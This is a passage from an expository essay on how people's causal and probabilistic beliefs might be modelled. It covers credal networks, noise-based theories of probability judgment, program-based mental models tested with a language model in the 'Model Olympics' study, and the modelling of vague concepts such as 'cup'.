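| Discard P(E) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Discard P(C) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Discard P(E given not C) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Move all four | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Widen P(C) | 0.30–0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.63–0.80 |

Discarding only P(E | C) doesn't work, because that probability would have to be 1.2.

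These models lead to different advice. Assuming nothing influences both frost and crop, preventing frost with heaters would make the chance of a small crop 20% in three of the models, but 24% or 37% in the others. So a contradiction about how common a cause is may not change its predicted effects, but one about what the cause does may.

Each repair also involves a choice that the gardener didn't make. Moving all four answers requires a measure of distance, and the sum of squares treats a change from 1% to 6% as the same size as one from 50% to 55%. Widening P(C) also turns P(E) into an interval, even though it seems to respect everything the gardener said. If we fixed P(E) at 0.5, P(C) would have to be 0.5 too, and we would have discarded the gardener's estimate of frost.

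### Bounds from a set of probabilities

The widened model is an example of a credal set, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. A credal network is a graph with a credal set for each variable, given the values of its direct causes. It represents all the ordinary probabilistic networks that one can build by picking a distribution from each set.

In *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020) show how to turn an SCM with discrete variables into a credal network when the distribution of the noise is unknown. The probabilities of the observed variables restrict the noise distribution but often do not determine it. The credal set contains every noise distribution consistent with those probabilities, and the effect of an intervention is bounded by its smallest and largest values across the set.

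Suppose the gardener withdraws the estimate P(E) = 0.5 but suspects that cold spring weather both brings frost and keeps bees from pollinating the trees. Years without frost may then have better crops partly because of better pollination, so we can no longer use P(E | not C) to predict what heaters would achieve. The bounds come from four steps.

1. Divide years into four types by how the crop would respond to frost. The crop might be small with or without frost, only with frost, only without frost, or in neither case. The noise determines a year's type and whether frost occurs, and a cold spring can make the two dependent.
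2. Turn the gardener's answers into constraints. Years with frost and a small crop must have total probability 0.24, those with frost and a normal crop 0.06, those with no frost and a small crop 0.14, and those with neither 0.56. Each total covers two of the four types, and the gardener's answers don't say how to divide it between them.
3. Intervene by replacing the equation for frost with the constant "no frost". Nothing changes in the 70% of years that had no frost anyway, which contribute 0.14 to the chance of a small crop.
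4. Find the extremes for the other 30% of years. Without frost, none of them might have a small crop, or all of them might. The chance of a small crop under the intervention is therefore between 0.14 and 0.44.

Further opinions narrow the range. If the gardener is sure that frost never improves a crop, any year with a normal crop despite frost would also have had one without it, and the upper bound falls to 0.38. Zaffalon and colleagues allow expert judgments like this as extra constraints. The range widens if the gardener's opinions are less definite. If we drop the assumption that frost never helps and let P(C) be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the bounds become 0.10 and 0.60, which may be too wide to help the gardener decide whether to buy heaters.

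Credal sets are also useful for counterfactuals on which a person has no firm opinion. In the doctor example, two models with the same forecasts and treatment effects gave different probabilities, 0.25 and 0.44, that an old patient in poor health would have moved well on a good diet. This probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.71 across all the noise distributions that fit the doctor's probabilities.

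Calculating exact bounds can take a very long time in large networks. In tests on randomly generated models, Zaffalon and colleagues found that the bounds were less than 0.1 apart on average. An approximate method could handle tree-shaped models with up to 141 observed variables within a minute, but only up to 38 when the graph was more densely connected.

A credal set can represent a missing or indefinite opinion, but not a contradictory one. Zaffalon and colleagues begin with a single probability distribution over the observed variables, which is coherent by definition. But no distribution satisfies all four of the gardener's original answers, so the credal set for those answers is empty until somebody relaxes one of them. Intervals don't make the answers about Linda coherent either because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, the conjunction rule also applies to upper and lower probabilities.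 The upper probability of "feminist teller" can't be higher than the upper probability of "teller", and the same holds for the lower probabilities.

### Coherent beliefs behind incoherent answers

People may instead have coherent credences that they report imprecisely. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate how probable an event is by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with some small probability d. The average estimate of an event with probability P is then

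(1 − 2d)P + d.

If d is 0.1, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 95% gets 86%. The noise therefore pulls estimates toward 50%. It also makes them vary, so the estimate for a conjunction is sometimes higher than the estimate for one of its parts.

The theory predicts that these distortions cancel out in some combinations of answers. According to probability theory,

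P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Two of the terms are positive and two are negative, so the extra d's cancel and the average should still be zero. Costello and Watts tested this with 83 people's estimates for Irish weather, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". People committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Rules of thumb that ignore probability theory don't easily explain why the errors would cancel like this.

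In a second experiment, with 66 people, the same sum averaged −3.9, and another sum that should have been zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts pool the two to get −0.01, but pooling makes the theory look better than it is, because each average is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent. Other predictions did better. The sum P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) has one more positive term than negative, so it should average d instead of zero. Four such sums had similar averages, and two sums that should average 2d averaged about twice as much. People with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (r = 0.57).

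Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) offer a different explanation in *The Bayesian Sampler*. Like the mutation sampler, their model assumes that people recall or imagine a small number of cases. But someone who has seen a single throw hit a coconut shouldn't conclude that every throw will, so people allow for the small sample by adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. With S successes in N cases, the estimate is

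(S + β) / (N + 2β).

If β is 1, one success in one case gives an estimate of 2/3. On average, this model gives the same estimates for simple events as the noise theory with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, eight cases and β = 1 correspond to d = 0.1. In this model, the pull toward 50% is a sensible correction that makes estimates more accurate but somewhat less coherent.

The two theories disagree about conditional probabilities. In the noise theory, people estimate P(A | B) by counting the cases that they read as both A and B, and dividing by those they read as B. As a result, the average answers still satisfy the law of total probability, which is the rule the gardener broke:

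P(A) = P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not B)P(not B).

In the Bayesian sampler, people adjust a conditional probability toward 50% as they do any other probability, so the average answers can break this law when A and B are strongly related. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two such pairs of weather descriptions. "Icy" and "frosty" are both rare in England, and "normal" and "typical" are both common. For each pair, they calculated four sums that should average zero according to the noise theory. The sampler predicts averages above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common one. Seven of the eight averages differed significantly from zero in the predicted direction.

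The sampler also fitted the average answers of most individuals better, 40 of the 59 students in this experiment and 52 of 84 in another. For single answers, the sampler did better when the models assumed that people use no more than about 17 cases per answer, but the noise theory did as well or better when the models allowed more. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to choices, confidence and response times.

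The basic versions of these theories can't explain the original Linda results. If the estimates for "teller" and "feminist teller" are equally noisy, the second should be higher at most about half the time, but 85% of students judged it more probable. Costello and Watts reply that flaws in the experiment inflated this figure, and that better-controlled studies usually find rates of around 50% or lower. They also note that people commit the fallacy even when there is no resemblance to judge, as in questions about imaginary aliens.

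Later versions of both theories assume that people estimate conjunctions less reliably than simple events. Suppose the true credences are 5% for "teller" and 4% for "feminist teller", with d = 0.1 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The average estimates are then 14% and 17.8%, so the conjunction gets the higher estimate. This could explain why most people commit the fallacy, but the extra noise makes the theories easier to fit to almost any result. When a description points as strongly to one answer as Linda's does, resemblance is still the simpler explanation.

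Suppose the gardener's true credence in a small crop is 0.38 and each answer draws on eight imagined years, with β = 1. Under these theories, the answers will average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single answer of 0.5 would not be unusual. Instead of reconciling four single answers, an investigator could ask each question many times, average the answers, and correct for the pull toward 50% by calculating (average − d)/(1 − 2d). This requires an estimate of d for each person and enough time between repetitions for them to forget their earlier answers.

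The repair also assumes there is a coherent set of credences to recover. The weather experiments support this only for averages over many answers. In the first experiment, the sum that should have been zero had a standard deviation of 27 points, so one person's answers about one pair of events were often far from coherent.

### Mammograms and missing causes

Some errors may arise because a question doesn't match the causal model that a person uses to answer it. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this idea in 2007 with a puzzle about mammograms. McNair and Feeney (2014) describe the experiment in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*. In the standard version of the puzzle, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those women get a positive mammogram, and so do 15% of women without cancer. A woman with a positive result has about a 5% chance of having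 cancer, because 0.8% of all women are true positives and almost 15% are false positives. People often give a much higher answer because they ignore how rare cancer is, an error known as base-rate neglect.

The causal version explained the false positives by stating that 30% of women have a harmless cyst and that half of those women test positive. The correct answer is still about 5%. Roughly 45% of people got it right, compared with 15% for the standard version, and the share who neglected the base rate fell from about 30% to under 10%. Krynski and Tenenbaum propose that people first build a causal graph, then attach the numbers to it and calculate. In the standard version, the 15% false-positive rate doesn't belong to any cause in the graph, so people don't know how to use it. Krynski (2006) reports six experiments on this idea in the thesis *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge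 in Causal Learning*, and suggests that base-rate neglect may result from applying causal reasoning to purely statistical problems.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. McNair and Feeney point out that the causal version also gave four numbers, while the standard one gave three. When they gave both groups the same statistics, a causal story did not increase correct answers in their first experiment, although there was some evidence that it reduced base-rate neglect. It helped in two further experiments, but fewer people answered correctly than in Krynski and Tenenbaum's study.

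Even so, the finding suggests a way to choose among the gardener's repairs. "A small crop if there is no frost" is like the unexplained 15%, because it doesn't mention what else could spoil the crop. An investigator could ask about those causes. Suppose the gardener says that pollination fails in half of frost-free years, that this leads to a small crop three times out of four, and that nothing else spoils the crop in frost-free years. The chance of a small crop without frost is then 0.375, not 0.2, and the overall chance is 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.375, or about 0.50, as the gardener first said. The gardener's own beliefs would then give the investigator a reason to discard the 0.2, although the model would need another variable for pollination.

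## Sports tournaments with new considerations and models built on the spot

The gardener's model needed another variable as soon as somebody asked what else could spoil the crop. New considerations also come up in ordinary conversation, and people take them into account at once. If a friend says that Kay beat Avery in a one-on-one tug-of-war, we conclude that Kay is probably strong. If the friend adds that Kay had just had an energy drink, we are less sure, although few of us were thinking about energy drinks before.

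Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested this ability with the Model Olympics, a set of short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. In every sport, each athlete's strength stays the same all day. Effort varies from match to match in tug-of-war and canoe racing, as does shooting accuracy in the biathlon.

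In one story, Peyton, Avery, Blake and Casey compete in pairs. Peyton has a different partner in each of three matches and loses all three. Participants then answered eight questions: three about how strong particular athletes are, three about the same athletes' effort in a particular match, and two about who would win new matches and by how much. They answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, which let them show how uncertain they were.

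| Experiment | What the story explained | Judges | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variables and how they combine to produce the results | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | The variables only | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | The variables only, plus a comment from another participant | 20 | 9 |

The comments in the third experiment came from 20 other people, who acted as sports commentators and added details that changed their own predictions. For example, one athlete was new to canoe racing, another had barely slept, and another had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. Wong and colleagues used nine of the 81 comments, keeping only single sentences about one athlete and leaving out comments about general conditions, such as rain. The experiment therefore tests whether people can add a detail to a model, but not whether they can reorganize the whole model.

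### Why one graph is not enough

An SCM can represent any one of these stories. The story about Peyton needs four strengths, twelve efforts (one for each athlete in each match) and three results. But the last two questions introduce a fifth athlete, Gale, and two more matches, each with four efforts and a result. Other stories have different teams, so the arrows change too, because an athlete's strength affects a result only if the athlete took part. A comment about an energy drink adds a new kind of variable. A modeler could include spare variables for drinks, injuries and sleep in one large graph, but nobody can list everything a commentator might mention.

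In 2004, Alison Gopnik and colleagues proposed that children learn causal maps in the form of Bayes nets, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. A Bayes net can describe what a child believes about a familiar toy, but not how the child comes up with a graph for an unfamiliar one. In 2007, Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths and Sourabh Niyogi suggested that people have theories that generate causal graphs, much as a grammar generates sentences.

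Lange and Kording illustrate this idea with a balloon falling onto a porcupine. Hardly anyone has seen this, but anyone who knows that needles pop balloons can guess the result. Similarly, a theory about switches would supply the arrow from the unfamiliar button in the dark room to the lights.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford in 2013, and Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and Tobias Gerstenberg in 2015, went further and treated mental models as programs. A probabilistic program is a program with random choices whose runs generate possible situations and which one can condition on evidence. A simple program for tug-of-war might work like this:

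1. The first time a run involves a particular athlete, draw the athlete's strength at random and store it. Let it be 10 or 8 with equal probability.
2. For each athlete in each match, draw an effort, which is full with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2.
3. Multiply strength by effort to get each athlete's pull. The team with the larger total pull wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. Run the program many times, discard every run that contradicts the story, and count the answers in the remaining runs.

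These rules work for any number of athletes and matches. If Kay beats Avery one-on-one, the chance that Kay is the stronger type rises from 50% to 67%, and Kay's chance of beating a newcomer in the next match rises from 50% to 56%.

The original program did not mention energy drinks, but adding them takes only one more rule. In one of the programs in the study, the drink multiplies an athlete's pull by 1.3. If Kay has had the drink, Kay would beat Avery 84% of the time whichever strength Kay has, so the drink explains away the win, which is no longer evidence of strength. The chance that Kay is the stronger type returns to 50%, and so does Kay's chance of beating the newcomer once the drink has worn off.

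Programs also support counterfactuals. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) treats a program's random draws much like the noise terms of an SCM. To find out whether Kay would have won without the drink, we keep the draws, remove the drink and run the program again. Kay wins 84% of runs with the drink and 50% without it, and the drink never turns a win into a loss. So if Kay won with the drink, there is about a 60% chance (0.50/0.84) that Kay would have won without it.

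### A system that writes a program for each story

For the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues wrote a program for each sport by hand. These programs had no way to represent the comments in the third experiment. The researchers therefore built a system that writes a new program for every story, using Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and a programming language called WebPPL. It works in five steps:

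1. Translate the results, comments and questions into code. At this stage, a phrase such as "pulled a muscle" becomes the name of a function that has no definition yet.
2. Write down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches.
3. List the variables and what each depends on. The language model writes eight versions of steps 2 and 3, scores them and keeps the best.
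4. Write a program that defines all the functions.
5. Run the program and discard runs that contradict the story, until 1,000 runs remain, or 500 in the third experiment.

The system repeated this process ten times for each story to simulate ten participants. For comparison, the researchers had the same language model answer the questions without a program, either directly or after reasoning in writing. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), which applies the idea of mental programs to reasoning about other minds, explains that a language model suits this system because it has broad general knowledge and can write code.

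### How well the programs matched people's answers

In all three experiments, the programs' average answers generally matched people's about as well as two random halves of the participants matched each other. The spread of the programs' answers was also about as close to the spread of people's as could be expected. The language model on its own usually matched people less well, especially in the third experiment and in canoe racing, although it did about as well as the programs in the biathlon. It tended to give too much weight to surprising results. If a usually successful athlete lost once to a weaker one, it sometimes rated the weaker athlete as stronger, while people and the programs relied more on the other matches.

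These results support the idea that people build small models for the occasion, but the test was not very strict. People's answers varied a lot, so it was fairly easy for the system to agree with them as well as they agreed with each other. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models. Wong and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to do better without programs, but also to write better programs. The system also had help from example programs for the other sports in its instructions, and it often failed to make an injury affect later matches until the researchers gave it functions for the order of events.

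Two further limitations matter more for whether people have SCMs. First, Wong and colleagues combined many participants' answers for every comparison, so their results don't show that any one person's eight answers fit a single program. The experiments on repeated questions and weather forecasts give reason to doubt that one person's answers would.

Second, the questions covered only what was true or what would happen next, not what would happen if somebody changed something, so a program could predict well but get causes wrong. For example, one commentator wrote that Quinn was new to canoe racing and had spent little time on the water. One of the resulting programs defines an inexperienced racer as someone with low strength and low effort. Learning that Quinn is inexperienced then correctly lowers the estimate of Quinn's speed. But the program's causal arrows run from strength and effort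 to inexperience, so making Quinn more experienced would not make Quinn any faster.

### A program that breaks a rule of SCMs

Programs can do more than describe many SCMs compactly. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, give an example that no SCM with the same variables can represent. Alf's neighbors, Bea and Cam, would each like to help if Alf were ever in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. When they hear that Alf is in trouble, each looks to see whether the other is helping. Neither is, so both get ready and go, without checking again. Two statements then seem true:

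- If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both help.
- If Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would not help.

Together, these statements break Composition, the rule that if making A true would make B and C true, then making both A and B true would also make C true. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) includes Composition among the axioms that SCMs satisfy, even when their graphs contain loops.

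An SCM can't break the rule because the equation that determines whether Cam helps, given what happens to Alf and Bea, would need two different outputs for the same inputs. When Alf is in trouble and Bea helps, the first statement requires the output to be that Cam helps, and the second requires it to be that Cam does not.

A program can satisfy both statements because it carries out its instructions in order. Suppose nobody is helping at the start:

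1. If Alf is in trouble, record whether Bea is helping and whether Cam is helping.
2. If Alf is in trouble and the record says that Cam was not helping, make Bea help.
3. If Alf is in trouble and the record says that Bea was not helping, make Cam help.

An intervention on a program sets a variable at the start and ignores any later instruction to change it. If we intervene only to put Alf in trouble, the record shows that nobody was helping, so both neighbors help. If we also set Bea to helping, the record shows that she was helping, so Cam stays at home.

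The obvious reply is that "Bea helps" is ambiguous about time. We can use one variable for whether Bea is helping when Cam looks, and another for whether she helps later. The first statement is about the later variable, while the second sets the earlier one, so Composition is no longer violated. Ibeling and Icard agree that this repair, which is the same as in the domino example, works. But they think it is too strict to require explicit times in every case, partly because we may not know the order of events inside a program. For example, an image generator might include clouds and blue sky when someone asks for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when someone asks for a cityscape with a blue sky. Its users may not know which steps inside the program cause this difference.

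The reply is more convincing for human beliefs than for image generators, because we can ask a person whether Bea set off before Cam looked. Ibeling and Icard also rely on intuition about the two statements and do not test whether people accept both. But the repair adds variables that the person may never have distinguished, and a person who has no opinion about the timing can't help the modeler define them.

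If any program could be a mental model, very few general rules about "what if" statements would remain: whatever we set would stay set, and anything that follows logically from what would happen would also happen. Without Composition, knowing what someone thinks would happen if Alf were in trouble would tell us little about what they think would happen if Alf were in trouble and Bea helped. An investigator would have to ask about each combination separately.

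Sometimes an SCM lacks a variable for the action itself. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) describes a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell and the house turns over the other. Both shells always end up turned over, but Suzy wins the dollar only if she turned over the one hiding it. An SCM whose only variables are the two shells and her winnings can't represent this, because the final state of the shells doesn't determine whether she wins.

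Adding a variable for Suzy's choice solves the problem. Peters and Halpern find it more natural to use a generalized model that directly lists the possible outcomes of each intervention. But such a model need not have a causal graph, so Pearl's methods for calculating effects from a graph no longer apply.

### One SCM with infinitely many variables

Another way to keep SCMs is to use a single one with a variable for everything that might come up. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) develops SCMs with infinitely many variables. Its example is a radar screen showing blips from an unknown number of aircraft. Somebody watching the screen may believe that if there had been five more aircraft, at least two would have been dangerously close to each other. The SCM could have a variable for the 77th aircraft's position, which takes the value "undefined" if there are fewer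 than 77 aircraft.

Ibeling and Icard prove that programs and SCMs of this kind give the same answers to "what if" questions under certain conditions. The SCM's equations must be computable, and each variable may depend only on earlier ones. The program must satisfy four conditions:

- It writes each variable at most once.
- Variables influence only later variables, in an order that starts at a first moment and proceeds in steps.
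- If we fix some variables at the values they would have had anyway, nothing else changes.
- Every variable eventually gets a value, whatever computable intervention we make.

Composition holds for all these models. The program for Alf's neighbors fails the third condition because fixing Bea's decision to help, which she would have made anyway, changes what Cam does. The tug-of-war program can meet all four conditions because it draws each strength and effort once and can work through the matches in order. An SCM can therefore represent it, including the strengths of athletes nobody has mentioned yet.

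Infinitely many variables create new difficulties. Peters and Halpern describe an endless chain in which X₁ copies X₂, X₂ copies X₃, and so on. The chain contains no loops, but its equations have two solutions, with every variable equal to 0 or every variable equal to 1. Ibeling and Icard avoid this by requiring time to have a first moment and advance in separate steps. That requirement suits a series of matches better than continuous motion, because continuous time always has another moment between any two. A modeler of continuous motion can divide time into short steps, but then has to choose their length and check that the answers don't depend on it. There may also be no general procedure for determining from a program which variables influence which others, so an equivalent SCM can exist even if no one can draw its arrows.

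### What an abstraction map could match

These results show that one very large SCM could describe a person's beliefs if the small models they build all agree. Wong and colleagues describe each small model as an approximation:

P(answer | small model) ≈ P(answer | story, everything the person knows).

The right-hand side assumes that everything a person knows is coherent enough to give a definite probability. But a person may have no standing SCM, only the ability to build small ones when a question comes up, and these may be inconsistent with each other.

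Models built on the spot could disagree, as an example from the Model Olympics shows. The description of tug-of-war in the first experiment defines a team's pull as the total of its members' pulls, but a program from the third experiment uses the average. Every team in the first two experiments had two members, so both rules would pick the same winner in every match. Suppose instead that two teams each have two members who each pull with a force of 10, and a coach adds a third person with a pull of 4 to one team. The larger team wins by 24 to 20 if we use totals, but loses by 8 to 10 if we use averages. Someone could easily use totals on one occasion and averages on another without noticing.

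This makes it unclear what the target of an abstraction map from an AI's model to the person's should be. One option is a separate map for each small model. This stays close to what the person was thinking at the time, but the maps may conflict. For example, if the person wants the stronger team to win, the AI has to know whether "stronger" means the total or the average, and the person's two models give different answers.

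Another option is the single large model that the small ones are supposed to approximate, such as Wentworth's lazily evaluated graph. It provides a single target, but somebody has to decide between totals and averages first. The resulting model idealizes the person's beliefs, replacing them with a tidier version that the person may never have held.

The target could also be the process by which the person builds models. Matching this process would help an AI predict how the person would think about a new situation, such as an injury nobody has mentioned before. But an abstraction map relates two causal models, and this process is not itself a causal model. One could extend the definition to require a map for every model the process might produce, with all the maps treating shared variables the same way. Kay's strength would then have to correspond to the same quantity in the AI's model whether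 the story mentions an energy drink or an injured shoulder.

Researchers could test whether people's models are consistent enough for this by asking the same person about Kay in several stories that differ only in irrelevant details. The closest evidence from the Model Olympics is a comparison between the first two experiments, which used the same patterns of results but explained the sports in different amounts of detail. The average answers were similar overall, but less so for canoe racing. Wong and colleagues suggest that people given less detail had to work out for themselves how strength and effort affect a race, and thought of ways that weren't in the detailed description. Because the comparison uses group averages, it can't show whether one person's models are consistent from one story to the next.

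## Cups, bowls and other concepts without sharp edges

"Stronger" had two exact meanings in the tug-of-war stories, but many everyday words have no exact meaning. In 1973, the linguist William Labov published an experiment on the word "cup". He showed people line drawings of vessels, some about as wide as they were deep and others much wider, and asked them to name each one. People called the narrow vessels cups and the widest ones bowls, but they did not all switch at the same width. Labov also asked them to imagine that the vessels held coffee or mashed potatoes. They called some vessels cups when they imagined coffee in them and bowls when they imagined mashed potatoes.

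Labov turned the results into a formula, which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a set of course notes, reproduces. Suppose a vessel's width is (1 + r) times its depth. If r is below a lower limit r_b, people always say "cup", and if it is above an upper limit r_t, they never do. In between, the probability of "cup" is

(r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b).

Eight features raise the lower limit: a single handle, a saucer, tapering sides, a circular cross-section, an opaque and glassy material such as china, and use for food, for liquid food and for hot liquid food. A vessel with more of these features can be wider and still be a cup.

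A vessel 9 cm wide and 5 cm deep has r = 0.8. If r_b is 0.6 when the vessel holds coffee, and r_t is always 1 higher than r_b, people say "cup" 80% of the time. Mashed potatoes are neither liquid nor a hot drink, so two features no longer apply when the vessel holds them. If each feature contributed 0.2 to r_b, r_b falls to 0.2 and people say "cup" only 40% of the time.

An SCM can represent all this if the variable is the name that somebody gives the vessel. The name's direct causes are the vessel's shape, features and contents, and a noise term determines which word is used given those causes. Interventions also make sense, since replacing the coffee with potatoes lowers the chance that somebody calls the vessel a "cup" from 80% to 40%. It is harder to include a variable for whether the vessel *is* a cup, because that variable needs a fixed set of values, and someone who has measured the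 vessel and looked inside may still be unable to say which value applies.

### Four ways to give "cup" a value

The simplest way is to assume a sharp cut-off that the person is unsure of. Suppose a vessel is a cup if its width divided by its depth is below the cut-off, and the person considers every cut-off from 1.6 to 2.6 equally likely. The 9 cm vessel has a ratio of 1.8, so it is a cup with probability 0.8, the same probability as in Labov's formula.

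All vessels have to share this uncertain cut-off. A second vessel with a ratio of 1.9 is a cup with probability 0.7. If each vessel had its own independent noise term, there would be a 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% chance that the wider vessel is a cup and the narrower one isn't, which nobody believes. With a shared cut-off, the chance is zero. But the model now contains a fact about where cups end that no measurement or dictionary would reveal, and the person may doubt that there is such a fact.

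Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 fuzzy set theory gives each object a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so the vessel could be a cup to degree 0.8, without assuming the hidden fact. Zadeh's rules make the degree of "not a cup" 0.2 and the degree of "A and B" the smaller of the degrees of A and B.

The rule for "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, so it can give a contradiction a degree above zero, as Hans Kamp objected in 1975. A vessel that is a cup to degree 0.8 is "a cup and not a cup" to degree 0.2. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish, but the rule can't give it a higher degree for "pet fish" than for "pet" or "fish". Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, reply that most of these problems come from fuzzy logic and disappear if we consider every acceptable way of making the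 words precise. No vessel is both a cup and not a cup under any cut-off, so the contradiction gets zero. If 80% of the acceptable cut-offs make the vessel a cup, its degree is still 0.8.

The guppy is a weaker objection than the contradiction, because a guppy is fully a fish even if it is not a typical one. Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, makes the same point about ostriches, which are atypical but clearly birds. Douven also tested the rule for "and" by showing 205 people vessels in 49 shapes and ten shades from green to blue, and asking how strongly they agreed that each was a blue vase. Earlier experiments had provided a way to calculate how blue each shade was and how much of a vase each shape was. For example, one shape was a vase to degree 0.78 and one shade was blue to degree 0.89, so under Zadeh's rule a vessel with both is a blue vase to degree 0.78.

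Overall, Zadeh's rule fitted the answers poorly (R² = 0.41). The best of 15 rules from the literature reached 0.64, and a statistical model that used the two degrees as separate predictors reached 0.81. The last model had an advantage because it could weight color and shape differently for each participant, but the gap is large. This failure is less serious for an SCM than for fuzzy logic, because "blue vase" can have its own equation with the two degrees as inputs. However, the modeler then needs a new equation for every combination of concepts that people use.

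Neither method so far explains where the 0.8 comes from. *Meanings as Conceptual Structures* (Gärdenfors, 1995) proposes representing meanings in conceptual spaces, where each object is a point, similar objects are close together, and a concept is a region. In the standard version, an object falls under the concept whose prototype, or most typical example, is nearest. Because several examples may be equally typical, Decock and Douven choose one prototype for each concept, draw boundaries halfway between the prototypes, and repeat this for every possible combination of prototypes. An object's degree of membership in a concept is the share of combinations that put it inside that concept's region.

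Suppose that only the ratio of width to depth matters, that ratios of 1.0 and 1.4 are typical of cups, and that 2.4 and 3.0 are typical of bowls. The four possible boundaries are 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2. The 9 cm vessel counts as a cup under three of them, so its degree of membership in the cup category is 0.75.

To test this method's predictions, Douven had more than 1,000 people rate how similar the 49 shapes were, used the ratings to construct a space, and found out which shapes people considered typical bowls and vases. The degrees calculated from the space closely matched the judgments of over 500 other people. The test did not include "cup" because few people considered any of the shapes a typical cup. The regions also depend on which concepts divide the space. If "mug" is one of them, some vessels that would otherwise be cups become mugs.

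A fourth method treats the threshold as something that a listener works out from context. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman developed it in 2017 for adjectives such as "tall". As Linglib, a code library for linguistics, summarizes their model, a listener who hears an utterance u infers the state of the world s and the threshold θ together:

P(s, θ | u) ∝ P(u | s, θ) × P(s) × P(θ).

Here P(u | s, θ) is the probability that a speaker trying to be informative would say u. If the threshold for "tall" is very low, the listener learns almost nothing from the word, so an informative speaker has little reason to use it. If the threshold is very high, the word applies to hardly anybody. The most likely threshold is therefore in between.

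To apply this to "cup", suppose again that only the ratio matters, and that the threshold is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.1. A speaker has one vessel in mind and either says "cup" or says nothing, with the probability of each proportional to the chance that it leads the listener to pick the right vessel. If a share p of the vessels in the room count as cups, the speaker says "cup" with probability p/(1 + p).

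A vessel is more likely to count as a cup where there are few narrower ones. In one kitchen, 10% of the vessels have a ratio below 1.5, 40% are like the 9 cm vessel, and the rest have a ratio above 2.1. The speaker says "cup" with probability 0.09 under the strict threshold and 0.33 under the loose one. A listener who hears the word therefore gives the loose threshold, under which the 9 cm vessel is a cup, a probability of 79%. In a café where 80% of the vessels are narrow and 10% are like the 9 cm vessel, that probability is 52%.

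### What do(cup) would change

The four methods give similar numbers for the vessel, but they disagree about what it would mean to make something a cup.

| Method | The 9 cm vessel | What do(cup) would change |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sharp cut-off | A cup with probability 0.8 | Only what follows from being a cup, such as which shelf the vessel belongs on. It stays 9 cm wide. |
| Degree of membership | A cup to degree 0.8 | The same, but the model must also specify what follows from each degree. |
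| Region in a space | A cup to degree 0.75 | The vessel itself, which has to move into the region. |
| Threshold from context | A cup with probability 0.79 or 0.52 | The meaning of the word, if one sets the threshold. Nothing happens to the vessel. |

Only the region matches what a potter would understand by "make this a cup", but the instruction is still incomplete. Either narrowing the vessel to 7 cm or deepening it to 6.4 cm would put it well inside the region. If the sides are straight, narrowing it makes it hold about 40% less coffee, while deepening it makes it hold 28% more.

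### Uncertainty, vagueness and variation

An 80% chance that something is a cup can describe three situations. The vessel may be in a closed box, so that nobody knows its width. It may be on the table, fully measured, and still be a borderline case. Or four people in five may call it a cup while the fifth calls it a bowl. An SCM's probabilities describe the first situation well, because every variable in an SCM has a definite value, even if nobody knows it. Opening the box and measuring the vessel would resolve the first situation, but measurement doesn't resolve the other two.

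*An Introduction to Cognitive Linguistics* describes a museum that the philosopher Max Black imagined, where a long line of exhibits begins with a Chippendale chair and ends with a small lump of wood. Each exhibit differs from the next by the smallest noticeable amount. Visitors can inspect every exhibit, and each has clear edges, but they still can't say where the chairs stop. A knee or a valley is vague in another way, because the object itself has no clear edge. A mountain is vague in both ways, because it is unclear how far a mountain extends and which hills are mountains.

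For *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg measured how much people's judgments about categories vary. They asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked again in another session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with each other about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about them.

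The second session matters because one round of answers can't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Suppose 80% of people call a vessel a cup in the first session. If each person has a fixed opinion, nobody will change their answer in the second. If every person says "cup" with probability 0.8 each time, 32% will change their answer (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

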